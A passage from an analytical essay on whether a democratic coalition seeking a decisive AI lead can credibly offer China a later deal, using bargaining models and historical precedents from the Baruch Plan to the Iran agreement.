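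Tighter security, which Katzke and Futerman thought would give Beijing more reason to attack, could also make the attack more violent. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. The coalition's first step, securing its own supply chain and laboratories, would make both harder.

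The coalition could use sabotage too. Hendrycks and his co-authors have little faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They instead want the threat of sabotage to give each side leverage to demand inspections. A Chinese leadership that would cheat on a voluntary agreement might comply with limits if it knew the Americans could sabotage a secret project. In that case, even a China determined to race could be pressured into accepting limits before the coalition had a decisive lead.

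### Nuclear weapons and the right to refuse

If the coalition does get far ahead, it will still face a country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish subnuclear dominance, which lets a state subdue its opponents in many ways but not escape nuclear retaliation, from a strategic monopoly, which lets it escape retaliation too. Amodei's "robust military superiority" could mean either.

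In his January essay, Amodei doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against powerful AI. An AI might find nuclear submarines, attack the satellites that detect launches, or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. Even if the weapons still worked, an attacker might use drone swarms and bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over them. Delaney thinks early superintelligence might well fail to overcome deterrence. Governments can keep their command systems disconnected from outside networks, and a partly successful disarming attack could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation.

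Amodei raises these doubts about nuclear deterrence to explain why democracies shouldn't rely on their own nuclear weapons for protection against China. Chinese leaders can draw the same conclusion about China's weapons. If they expect deterrence to fail, they have a strong reason to attack before the coalition is ready. If they expect it to hold, they can turn down the coalition's later offer without much fear of invasion.

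China's leaders might also refuse the deal because they expected their position to improve. Amodei estimates that export controls work for only a few years, so leaders who could hold out that long might prefer to wait for Chinese chips. The coalition would have to persuade them that its lead was growing faster than China's chip industry.

The January essay also gives the Communist Party more reason to think that accepting the deal would lead to its replacement. Amodei wants democracies to be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that nobody will be able to accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists.

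Punishing China for a refusal could also hurt the coalition. Delaney points out that even with a decisive advantage, a confrontation would take resources away from a booming American economy and might put American cities at risk. The coalition might find it easier to live with a refusal than to respond.

Proponents could reasonably answer that the strategy can succeed even if China refuses the deal. Amodei thinks a coalition that dominated powerful AI could defend itself and contain the autocracies with or without a deal. If China were determined to race, the lead would mainly serve to prevent Chinese dominance, and an agreement would be a bonus. But containment would have to last as long as China kept competing, and if Gan's pessimistic case is right, most of the danger of catastrophe would remain throughout that time.

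### How likely China must be to accept limits

In the earlier worked example, the first error led to a loss of 39 points. A kept agreement was worth 100 points, continued rivalry 40 and a catastrophe 0, with a 20% risk of catastrophe during a race. Calculating the loss from the second error also requires a value for Chinese dominance, assumed here to be 10 points.

Suppose Washington signs an early agreement and China secretly breaks it. Half the time the cheating succeeds and China becomes dominant. The other half, the Americans notice early enough to restore the rivalry. The race still carries its 20% risk, so the agreement is worth:

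0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40) = 20

If the coalition builds its lead instead, suppose there is a 30% chance that a beaten China takes the later offer. The entente strategy is then worth:

0.8 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40) = 46.4

The second error therefore costs 26.4 points. Let *w* be the probability that China is willing to accept limits. The early agreement is the better choice when:

95*w* + 20(1 − *w*) > 56*w* + 46.4(1 − *w*)

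This is true when *w* is above about 40%, which is the loss from the second error divided by the combined loss from both, or 26.4 / (39 + 26.4). Katzke and Futerman's payoffs give a much lower threshold, 11%, because in their table restraint against a racing China loses 1 point, while racing against a restrained China loses 8.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal.

| Assumption | Early agreement is better if the chance that China is willing exceeds |
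|---|---|
| Original numbers | about 40% |
| A willing China would take the later offer 90% of the time, not 50% | about 57% |
| A willing China would take the later offer 10% of the time | about 31% |
| Early talks with a willing China succeed only 80% of the time, and failure leaves a rivalry with no later offer | 50% |
| A determined China always refuses the later offer | about 24% |
| Chinese sabotage raises the risk of the entente strategy against a determined China from 20% to 30% | about 35% |
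| Inspections cut the chance that cheating succeeds from 50% to 10% | about 30% |

The chance that a willing China would accept the later offer has the largest effect because the harm from the first error depends heavily on it, although this chance is irrelevant if China is determined to race.

The table's values are invented, and someone who considered Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, or thought a race far more dangerous, would get different thresholds. With these values, an official who thinks there is a 20% chance that China is willing to reach an agreement should choose the entente strategy in every row, and one who thinks the chance is 60% should seek an early agreement. For anyone in between, the decision depends on practical matters such as how well inspectors could detect cheating and whether Beijing would believe the later offer.

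## Why a promise made from a decisive lead is hard to believe

Under the later offer, China would stop competing first and receive most of its benefits afterwards, when it could do little if the coalition stopped providing them. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep its promise. The problem would remain even if the coalition were sincere, because Chinese leaders would still have to ask why the coalition would keep providing the benefits once it needed nothing from China.

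### How a shift in power breaks a bargain

The standard account of this problem is political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). It starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides value, so some settlement should always leave both better off than fighting. States may fail to reach that settlement because each side hides or exaggerates its strength, but Fearon shows that they can also fail when neither has any secrets.

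Suppose two states settle a dispute afresh every year, and one of them is growing stronger. Its chance of winning a war is *p*₁ today and will be *p*₂ from next year on. Once it is stronger it will demand more, and the declining state will give in, because fighting would by then be even worse. The rising state might like to promise moderation, but nobody can hold it to that. The most it can do is give up everything in dispute this year. The declining state compares that one good year, followed by many bad ones, with fighting while its chances are still fairly good. It fights if:

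δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

Here *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values next year compared with this one. The more it values the future, the smaller the decline that will make it fight.

The declining state in this model fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, rather than an invasion. It understands its rival's motives perfectly, so good intentions don't solve the problem. Fearon thinks that Russia might have wanted to promise Austria and Germany restraint in the Balkans in 1914, but that such a promise was too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. Similarly, Chinese leaders could be certain that the coalition would never invade and still expect it to dictate terms on Taiwan or trade as soon as it could.

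In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict. In his model, two sides divide a pie of fixed size in each period, and either can use force to lock in a share, which destroys part of the pie. The side about to become stronger can offer its rival the whole pie today, but it can't credibly promise to accept less in later periods than it could then take by force, so the rival can count only on the remainder. If today's pie plus those remainders is worth less than what the rival can lock in now, the rival fights. In general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

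For states that care a lot about the future, Powell's condition simplifies. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the pie, and waiting raises the rising side's chance of winning by Δ, the other side fights when Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. It would fight a war that destroyed 20% of the pie to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points. No shift could justify a war that destroyed half the pie or more, as a nuclear war surely would. But if China could lock in its share with sabotage that destroyed only 5%, a shift of just over 5 points would be enough. The commitment problem is therefore more likely to lead to sabotage or a harder race than to a deliberate nuclear war, though sabotage could still escalate into one.

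### An example with ten periods

An invented example shows how large the coalition's promise would have to be. China and the coalition divide a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. If China races all-out or sabotages American projects now, it gets 0.3 a period, or 3.0 in all. The conflict wastes 0.2 a period, which leaves the coalition with 0.5, or 5.0 in all.

If China waits, the coalition's lead is secure after the first period. The coalition can give China at most 1 in that period, because that is the whole prize for the period. In the remaining nine periods, the coalition has no reason to give China anything, because China can no longer threaten it. Waiting therefore gets China at most 1 in total, which is less than it gets by acting now.

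Suppose the coalition could bind itself to give China a share *s* in each later period. Waiting would then be worth 1 + 9*s* to China, which is more than 3.0 when *s* is above about 0.22. With a binding promise of 0.25, China would get 3.25 instead of 3.0, and the coalition would get 6.75 instead of 5.0. If the promise isn't binding, the coalition can keep an extra 2.25 by breaking it once the second period arrives. Chinese leaders can work this out in the first period, so the coalition loses a deal that would have benefited both sides.

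The share that China needs depends on what it gets today and how far it trusts the promise.

| Situation | Later share that makes waiting better for China |
|---|---|
| The coalition gives the whole prize now | above about 0.22 |
| The coalition gives half the prize now | above about 0.28 |
| The coalition gives nothing now | above about 0.33 |
| The coalition gives the whole prize now, but China sees only a 50% chance that it will keep its word later | above about 0.44 |
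| The coalition gives the whole prize now, and China expects to catch up by the sixth period and secure 0.3 by itself from then on | above about 0.13 |

The entente strategy most resembles the row in which the coalition gives nothing now, because it postpones the benefits until the lead is secure and restricts China's access to chips in the meantime. The last row complicates Amodei's hope of turning a temporary lead into a durable one, because China can more easily accept a promise that has to last only a few periods. If the coalition made its lead permanent, its promise would have to last just as long.

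A slower shift in power would help. Suppose the share China could secure by acting fell by 0.03 each period, from 0.3 of each remaining prize in the first to 0.03 in the tenth. To match what China could get by acting, the coalition could then give it 0.57 in the first period, 0.51 in the second and 0.06 less each period after that. These concessions also add up to 3.0. China never has to trust a distant promise, because it can still hurt the coalition if the next concession doesn't come. This only works if the concessions begin early, but the entente strategy saves them for the end.

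### Why a leader might share anyway

The example assumes that a secure leader gives nothing, which may be too pessimistic. The coalition might lose very little by sharing, and its companies would earn money if they rented AI to Chinese users, as Amodei suggested. But Beijing would worry about the power to cut off access, which is also what reassures Washington.

A leader might also keep its word to protect its reputation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. This is a more modest promise than sharing the benefits, but Patell and Guest still find it hard to make credible if everyone knows that the United States will gain a decisive advantage.

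Patell and Guest describe two obstacles. The power shift problem is that penalties for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The type shift problem is that the people in charge, or their aims, may change. An American president could make a promise sincerely, and a successor, or the same president with unprecedented power, could decide to break it. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments might want to punish the United States but no longer be able to.

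A costly signal is an act that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of cost, and a decisive lead weakens all of them.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Would a leader that planned to break its word still send the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Yes, because avoiding a preventive attack is worth even more to it |
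| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Yes, for the same reason |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Yes, unless the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | Yes, unless the refund is worth more than that gain |

In the ten-period example, the penalty or refund would have to be worth more than 2.25, over twice the whole prize for one period. A more radical approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is for the leader to make itself unable to break its promise. For example, the United States might build AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack another country. Beijing would then need proof that the Americans had no secret system without this restriction, and that the restricted systems could not help to build one.

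Katzke and Futerman think no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic, because Chinese leaders will probably be unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage, whether the United States will gain one, and whether it would use that advantage against them. Reassurance would then only have to lower their fear enough that drastic action no longer seemed worth the risk. Proponents of the entente strategy make reassurance harder when they say publicly that a decisive advantage is possible and that they intend to obtain it.

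Fearon doubts that AI would shift power as abruptly as his 1995 argument requires. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even superintelligence would struggle to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming first strike would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it. A state facing a near-perfect missile shield could smuggle warheads into its enemy's territory. The United States has an enormous advantage in weapons over North Korea, which has a tiny economy, but still hasn't been able to invade it or make it give up its nuclear programme. Fearon thinks that in a crisis between nuclear powers, how much each side cares about the outcome matters at least as much as conventional strength, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

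If he is right, China's nuclear weapons give the coalition a lasting reason not to try to overthrow its government. They give it little reason to share medicines or computing power, since Beijing could hardly threaten nuclear war if the coalition stopped supplying them. The later offer promises both to leave China alone and to share, and deterrence supports only the first promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) draws a related distinction between guarantees that AI will not upset the balance of power and guarantees that it will not threaten another state's sovereignty even if the balance shifts. A coalition seeking a decisive lead cannot guarantee the balance of power, because it intends to upset it.

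### What a poor offer does to Chinese policy now

The commitment problem matters long before anyone makes the offer. If Chinese leaders expect a poor deal from a victorious coalition, they have reason to improve their position while they still can, even if they would have accepted mutual limits.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, share Bauschard's worry about a Chinese move against Taiwan. They think that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Party's rule, it might attack chokepoints in the chip supply, merge its AI industry into a national champion, or build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States could. They do not think Chinese leaders see AI that way yet, and they want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilise the Party's authority.

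Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They add that fear of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. AI capability is much harder to measure than stocks of planes or missiles, so the two governments may well disagree about who is ahead and by how much. The coalition could believe that its lead was already decisive and its offer generous, while Beijing believed it still had time to win.

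The coalition would find it hard to correct such a mistake. Fearon points out that states have reasons to exaggerate their strength, so rivals discount what they say, and that proving a military advantage may mean losing it. If the United States demonstrated what its best AI could do to Chinese networks, it would show Chinese engineers which weaknesses to fix.

### A deal with a government the coalition hopes to change

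The examples so far treat China as a single player that wants a larger share of the prize. But the Communist Party, which would decide whether to accept the offer, also wants to stay in power. Powell shows that this can prevent a settlement that would benefit the whole country, because a ruling group may prefer a larger share of a smaller prize to a settlement that makes it more likely to lose office.

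In the ten-period example, suppose the coalition offers China 0.5 in every later period, more than twice what China needs to accept. If the Party expects to be in power to receive only 40% of this, the offer is worth 0.2 a period to the Party, and it will prefer to race. Making the offer more generous to the Chinese people wouldn't necessarily help, because free access to powerful AI could save many lives in China but also give dissidents an effective way around the censors.

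Amodei's published views give the Party good grounds for this fear. He tied the 2024 bargain to promoting democracy, and his January 2026 essay considers the view that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. He presents this as a stronger version of his position, without clearly adopting it. But a Chinese official assessing a promise that has to last for decades would want to know whether the coalition might adopt that view later.

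Amodei's January 2026 recommendations are narrower. He wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI, and argues that large-scale surveillance and mass propaganda with powerful AI should in some cases count as crimes against humanity. He would limit democracies too, and regards AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda at home as entirely illegitimate. In principle, the coalition could offer China a deal in which both sides gave up these practices and each kept its own form of government.

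The Party might still see that as a threat to its rule, because it relies heavily on surveillance and censorship. It would also notice that the same essay proposes using democratic intelligence services to undermine autocracies from within. If the coalition continued this after a deal, China would have given up competing without gaining any security. If the coalition promised to stop, Beijing would have to trust it to end covert operations that are hard to observe.

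Corr's version of the deal ends with AI defeating Chinese censorship. Corr even imagines Beijing lifting the censorship voluntarily in return for AI's enormous benefits. A Party official who read this would have reason to suspect that each benefit offered was meant to weaken the Party's control.

Seeking both a deal with Beijing and democratic change in China makes the deal somewhat less credible. Proponents could resolve this conflict by choosing one aim. They could follow Aschenbrenner and guarantee noninterference, which would make a deal more attractive to Beijing but mean accepting AI-powered repression in China for as long as the deal lasted. Or they could keep democratic change as their aim and expect the Party to refuse until it had no choice. That position is morally defensible, but they would be using their lead to pressure the Party and could not count on a voluntary agreement.

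### The case that strong states can bind themselves

Some scholars of international relations think powerful states can make believable promises and that democracies are especially good at it. The best-known argument is in G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars build a new order. Dominating other states is expensive and provokes resistance, so Ikenberry argues that a winner can do better by joining institutions that limit how it uses its power. Weaker states then fear domination less and cooperate more willingly, so the winner spends less on enforcing its will. It gives up some gains now in return for an order that will still suit it when its advantage has faded.

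This gives the coalition a selfish reason to share, which the ten-period example left out. Ikenberry also argues that others might believe a democracy because its politics are relatively open, so foreign governments can see decisions coming and lobby against them. Institutions become harder to leave as more officials, companies and treaties depend on them. A coalition that put its offer to China into such institutions would lose more by breaking its word than one that relied on a president's assurance.

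The argument is weakest when applied to the most ambitious part of the entente strategy. In Ikenberry's account, a leading state restrains itself partly because it expects its power to decline. But if AI lets the leader use each generation of systems to build the next, as Amodei thinks possible, the leader may expect its advantage to grow and see little need to win other countries' goodwill.

In Fearon's theory, a rising state can also benefit from limiting its new strength or transferring some of it to its rival, because this removes the rival's reason to attack. In AI, that could mean letting China have more compute as the American lead grew, so that the gap never became decisive. Amodei rules this out, comparing chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He has reasons for wanting to deny China more compute, but his policy removes one of the most direct ways to make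 the later offer believable.

Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) describes how states can build trust without a common institution. A trustworthy state makes a concession that would hurt it if the other side took advantage. It has to be large enough that a state planning to cheat would not make it, but small enough that an honest state would survive being exploited. If the other side responds in kind, both can take larger risks. Kydd's approach fits an offer made early and in stages, while both sides can still hurt each other. Patell and Guest's objection becomes stronger as the lead grows, because a state that expects to dominate its rival completely can safely make almost any concession first.

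Research on whether democracies keep their commitments offers only partial support for believing the coalition's promise. Voters may punish leaders who break their word, and Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei in which the prospect of such punishment helped make assurances credible. Brett Ashley Leeds, in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), found that democracies were less likely than other states to violate their alliance treaties. But she also found violations more likely among major powers, and among states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. A coalition leader that had just become vastly stronger would fit that description. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch concluded in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004) that democracies may be less reliable than other states, partly because changing majorities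 can make their policies unstable.

Recent American politics could make the promise easier to believe in one respect and harder in another. Brundage and Werner suggest that a government less interested in leading a liberal international order may find it easier to strike a limited deal with Beijing, because it cares less about changing how China is governed. But that order includes many of the institutions that, according to Ikenberry, make American promises believable. The alliance studies also measure how states treat their friends, while China would be relying on a promise made to a defeated rival.

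## What happened to past offers made from strength

Strong states have made offers like this to weaker rivals before, and historians can now read some of what the weaker side said in private. The closest precedent, though not an exact match, is a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, made when only the United States had the bomb.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. In his speech (printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. It would also license research reactors and lease nuclear material for peaceful uses. Like Amodei, Baruch offered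 other countries the benefits of a technology if they stopped competing over its military use.

The difficulty was the order of events. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its know-how only after the controls were in "effective operation" and governments had agreed on punishments for violations. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and take control of it. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open its territory to foreigners and give up its mines while the Americans still had their bombs. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005), Washington meant to eliminate its stockpile only once no other state could build a bomb. Baruch also insisted that no great power should be able to veto punishment, at a time when the United States could usually count on a majority at the UN.

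Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within months, then work out controls, so the United States would take the first risk instead of the Soviet Union.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes the cables that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, exchanged that autumn. A scientific adviser had warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection altogether. Within a month, Molotov suggested adding permanent inspection bodies to the Soviet proposal, and Stalin agreed. Holloway still doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to deny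 the Americans any political gain from their monopoly.

The commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none on the last day of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, the plan was dead by early 1947. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had expected the American lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

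Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If only the first remark is true, Stalin was determined to race, and an American government that disarmed first would have made the second error. If the second is also true, Stalin may have refused partly because he did not believe the American promise, which is the commitment problem. The documents are not enough to establish how much each reason mattered. The Soviet Union did not accept the offer during four years of American monopoly, which is twice the AI lead that Amodei thought feasible.

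### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

By 1986, the Soviet Union had as large a nuclear arsenal as the United States, but its economy and electronics were far behind. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles, threatened to turn that technological gap into a military one.

In January 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials derided this as propaganda, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents. But Reagan welcomed the proposal, and his government debated it seriously. If the officials who derided it had prevailed, Washington might have made the first error with a leader who badly wanted limits.

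In October, the two men met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons within ten years. Reagan wanted to keep developing SDI, and he offered to share the defences with the Soviet Union once they worked. Gorbachev told him on the afternoon of 11 October that he could not take the offer seriously, according to the American record of the meeting (National Security Archive, *Memorandum of Conversation*, 1986). He said the United States would not even let his country have oil-drilling equipment, automated machine tools or dairy machinery, so he did not expect it to hand over its most advanced military technology.

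Gorbachev was judging a promise about the future by American export policy at the time. Chinese leaders could judge a later offer of an AI deal the same way, by the chips and chipmaking machines they cannot buy today. Gorbachev also had to consider who would keep the promise, because Reagan had little more than two years left in office and SDI would need much longer than that to produce anything to share.

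Shortly before the summit, Gorbachev told colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race because it was already at the limit of its capabilities, according to notes by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev. The entente strategy depends on a rival who expects to lose a race, but the offer to share did not persuade Gorbachev. He demanded something he could get immediately, a ten-year limit confining SDI research to the laboratory.

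Reagan refused, writing in his diary, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." Christopher Klein, writing for History, quotes that entry and Gorbachev's objection to scrapping weapons on Earth while opening an arms race in space. The National Security Archive (2006) concludes that the deal would have required "an exceptional level of trust", which neither side had yet developed. But the Los Angeles Times' *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says* (1986) reported that, on the day the talks failed, Gorbachev said his main concessions would remain on the table.

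### Scrapping battleships in Washington

In 1921, the United States offered to give up much of a naval lead it had not yet finished building. The United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that then decided naval strength. Britain still had the largest fleet. The Japanese delegation put the ratio of existing British, American and Japanese strength at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). But the United States had the largest economy and 15 capital ships under construction, and could expect to overtake Britain within a few years.

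In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, told the opening session that the United States would scrap all 15 capital ships it was building, on which it had already spent over $330 million. It would also scrap 15 old battleships, for a total of 30 ships and 845,740 tons (The Spectator, 1921). Britain would scrap 583,375 tons and Japan 448,928, making the American share about 45% of the total. None of the three countries would build another capital ship for ten years, and their fleets would settle at a ratio of 10 for the United States, 10 for Britain and 6 for Japan.

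The historian Sadao Asada describes the Japanese side in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, a collection edited by Goldstein and Maurer (1994). The navy's experts insisted on 70% of American strength, which they thought they needed to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, called 60% an unbearable humiliation. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, thought the greater danger was a race that Japan could not afford. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States, and he considered avoiding war with America through diplomacy the essence of national defence.

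He accepted 60%, and in return the powers agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Guam. The historian John Maurer explains in the same collection that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific at the start of any war. Japan therefore had some protection even if the Americans later became hostile, because they would lack the bases to attack quickly.

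The Americans also knew what Japan would accept. On 2 December, codebreakers under Herbert Yardley read a telegram in which Tokyo authorised its delegates to accept 60% if pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* says Hughes then "had only to continue to press". This may overstate the effect, since Asada found that Kato Tomosaburo had decided to accept almost as soon as he heard the proposal. But a stronger state can concede less if it can read its rival's messages, and a coalition with much better AI might well be able to read them.

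President Warren Harding also had domestic reasons for making Hughes' seemingly generous offer. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who discussed it with Harding beforehand, did not believe for a moment that Japan or Britain would accept. Harding expected that a refusal would rally Congress behind finishing the ships, so he could make a serious offer without losing much if it failed.

Maurer disagrees with analysts who think the treaty made little difference because voters would not have paid for the ships anyway. He points out that the British government had reluctantly decided to build if talks failed, and that most participants expected any agreement to allow a good deal of new construction.

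The navies began competing in cruisers and submarines, which the treaty did not limit by number. Hughes had proposed no limit on naval aircraft because governments could easily adapt commercial aircraft for military use. AI has the same problem, since a model that helps a company write software may also help an army.

Kato Kanji never accepted the result. On the day Japan agreed to 60%, someone saw him shouting, in tears, that his war with America had begun. He became vice-chief of the naval staff in 1922, and the following February Japan adopted a defence policy that treated war with the United States as inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo died that August. The treaty still stopped a battleship race for over a decade, until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave at the end of 1936. If one group of Chinese leaders negotiated a deal, their successors could resent it as Kato Kanji did, especially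 if it fixed China's inferiority in writing.

### NATO's two tracks

NATO's decision of December 1979 is the closest precedent for a hedged strategy, a policy of building a lead while keeping open a specific offer of mutual restraint. However, NATO did not start with a lead. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, an accurate mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, and NATO had no land-based missiles of comparable range in Europe.

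NATO (1979) announced that it would deploy 572 American missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles), starting in 1983. *The Demise of the INF Treaty* (European Leadership Network, 2019) recounts that NATO also offered talks on limiting both sides' missiles of this type, and expressed willingness to "halt, modify or reverse" its plans if the talks produced a concrete agreement. Moscow knew how many missiles were coming, when they would arrive and roughly what it could do to stop them. The three versions of the entente strategy give Beijing none of this information about the later offer.

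NATO also promised to withdraw 1,000 older nuclear warheads from Europe whatever Moscow did. The withdrawal was less of a concession than it seemed, because NATO was replacing the warheads with better weapons.

At first, the Soviet government refused to negotiate. Its spokesman Leonid Zamyatin said that NATO had destroyed the basis for negotiations and that Moscow was "not prepared to hold talks on such a basis", according to The Press' *Soviets reaffirm stand* (1979). But formal talks began in 1981. Reagan proposed the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Many people thought he had designed the proposal to fail. Maurer compares it to Harding's offer of 1921, since both would have helped justify a build-up if the other side refused.

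Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. The same month, a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, though historians disagree about how dangerous it was. Anyone recommending a hedged strategy should expect a period like this, when the threat has become real and talks have stopped.

Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty four years later, in December 1987. Gorbachev had insisted at Reykjavik that any agreement on these missiles depend on limits to SDI, but he dropped that condition in February 1987. The treaty eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles, of which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol from his country's head, so the deployment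 probably gave him a reason to sign.

However, an earlier Soviet leadership had walked out of arms talks because of the same American missiles. The main difference by 1987 was that Gorbachev was in charge and wanted to spend less on weapons. NATO's deployment gave the Americans something to trade, but it might have achieved nothing without a Soviet leader who was willing to make a deal.

NATO also had trouble with its own offer. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision* describes how the alliance thought it needed new missiles but lacked the political will to rule out trading them all away. An internal report of September 1979 said that arms control had to be "a complement to, not a substitute for" the new weapons. Some allies were therefore alarmed when Moscow accepted the zero option. A coalition that offers to restrain its AI development should decide beforehand whether it wants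 the offer accepted.

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. In December 2018, NATO concluded that Russia had fielded a missile that violated it, and the United States withdrew the following August. Inspections had ended in 2001, on the schedule set by the treaty.

### Libya and Iran after they signed

Libya shows what can happen to a weak state that gives up its weapons first. Muammar Gaddafi's government had chemical weapons and had bought nuclear equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, though it was far from having a bomb. In December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, it agreed to abandon both programmes. Within weeks, American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

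Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock (2005), in *Who "Won" Libya?*, considered the deal with Libya a success for diplomacy backed by pressure. They thought it worked partly because Washington and London asked for a change of policy and reassured Gaddafi that they were not seeking to overthrow him.

The Libyans soon complained that the rewards were coming too slowly. In November 2009, they delayed a shipment of highly enriched uranium to Russia, and Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told the American ambassador that Libya was fed up with how slowly relations were improving. The uranium left the next month, after which Libya had little left to withhold.

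In March 2011, NATO countries began bombing Gaddafi's forces, which were attacking rebels and threatening the city of Benghazi. Rebels killed him in October. The intervention helped bring down a government that had disarmed eight years earlier under a bargain with George W. Bush and Tony Blair, who were no longer in office. The NATO governments could say that they had never signed a promise to protect Gaddafi from his own people, and that preventing a massacre was a good reason to intervene.

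North Korea's foreign ministry said that March that the bargain had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. This was propaganda from a state with its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons, and Gaddafi might have fallen even if he had kept his programme, which had never produced a bomb. But the Chinese Communist Party could reasonably see Libya as a warning. The coalition might sincerely promise not to interfere and still feel obliged to act during a future uprising in China, particularly if it was still committed to preventing human rights abuses there.

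Iran kept more of its bargaining power. Under its July 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, it cut its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. Most of the sanctions relief followed in January 2016, after international inspectors confirmed these steps. Iran could still rebuild its stock of enriched uranium if the deal broke down.

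The drafters had found a way around the veto that troubled Baruch. If Iran cheated, any of the major powers in the deal could bring back UN sanctions, and no other country could veto their return. But Iran had no similar protection if the United States broke its promises. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen".

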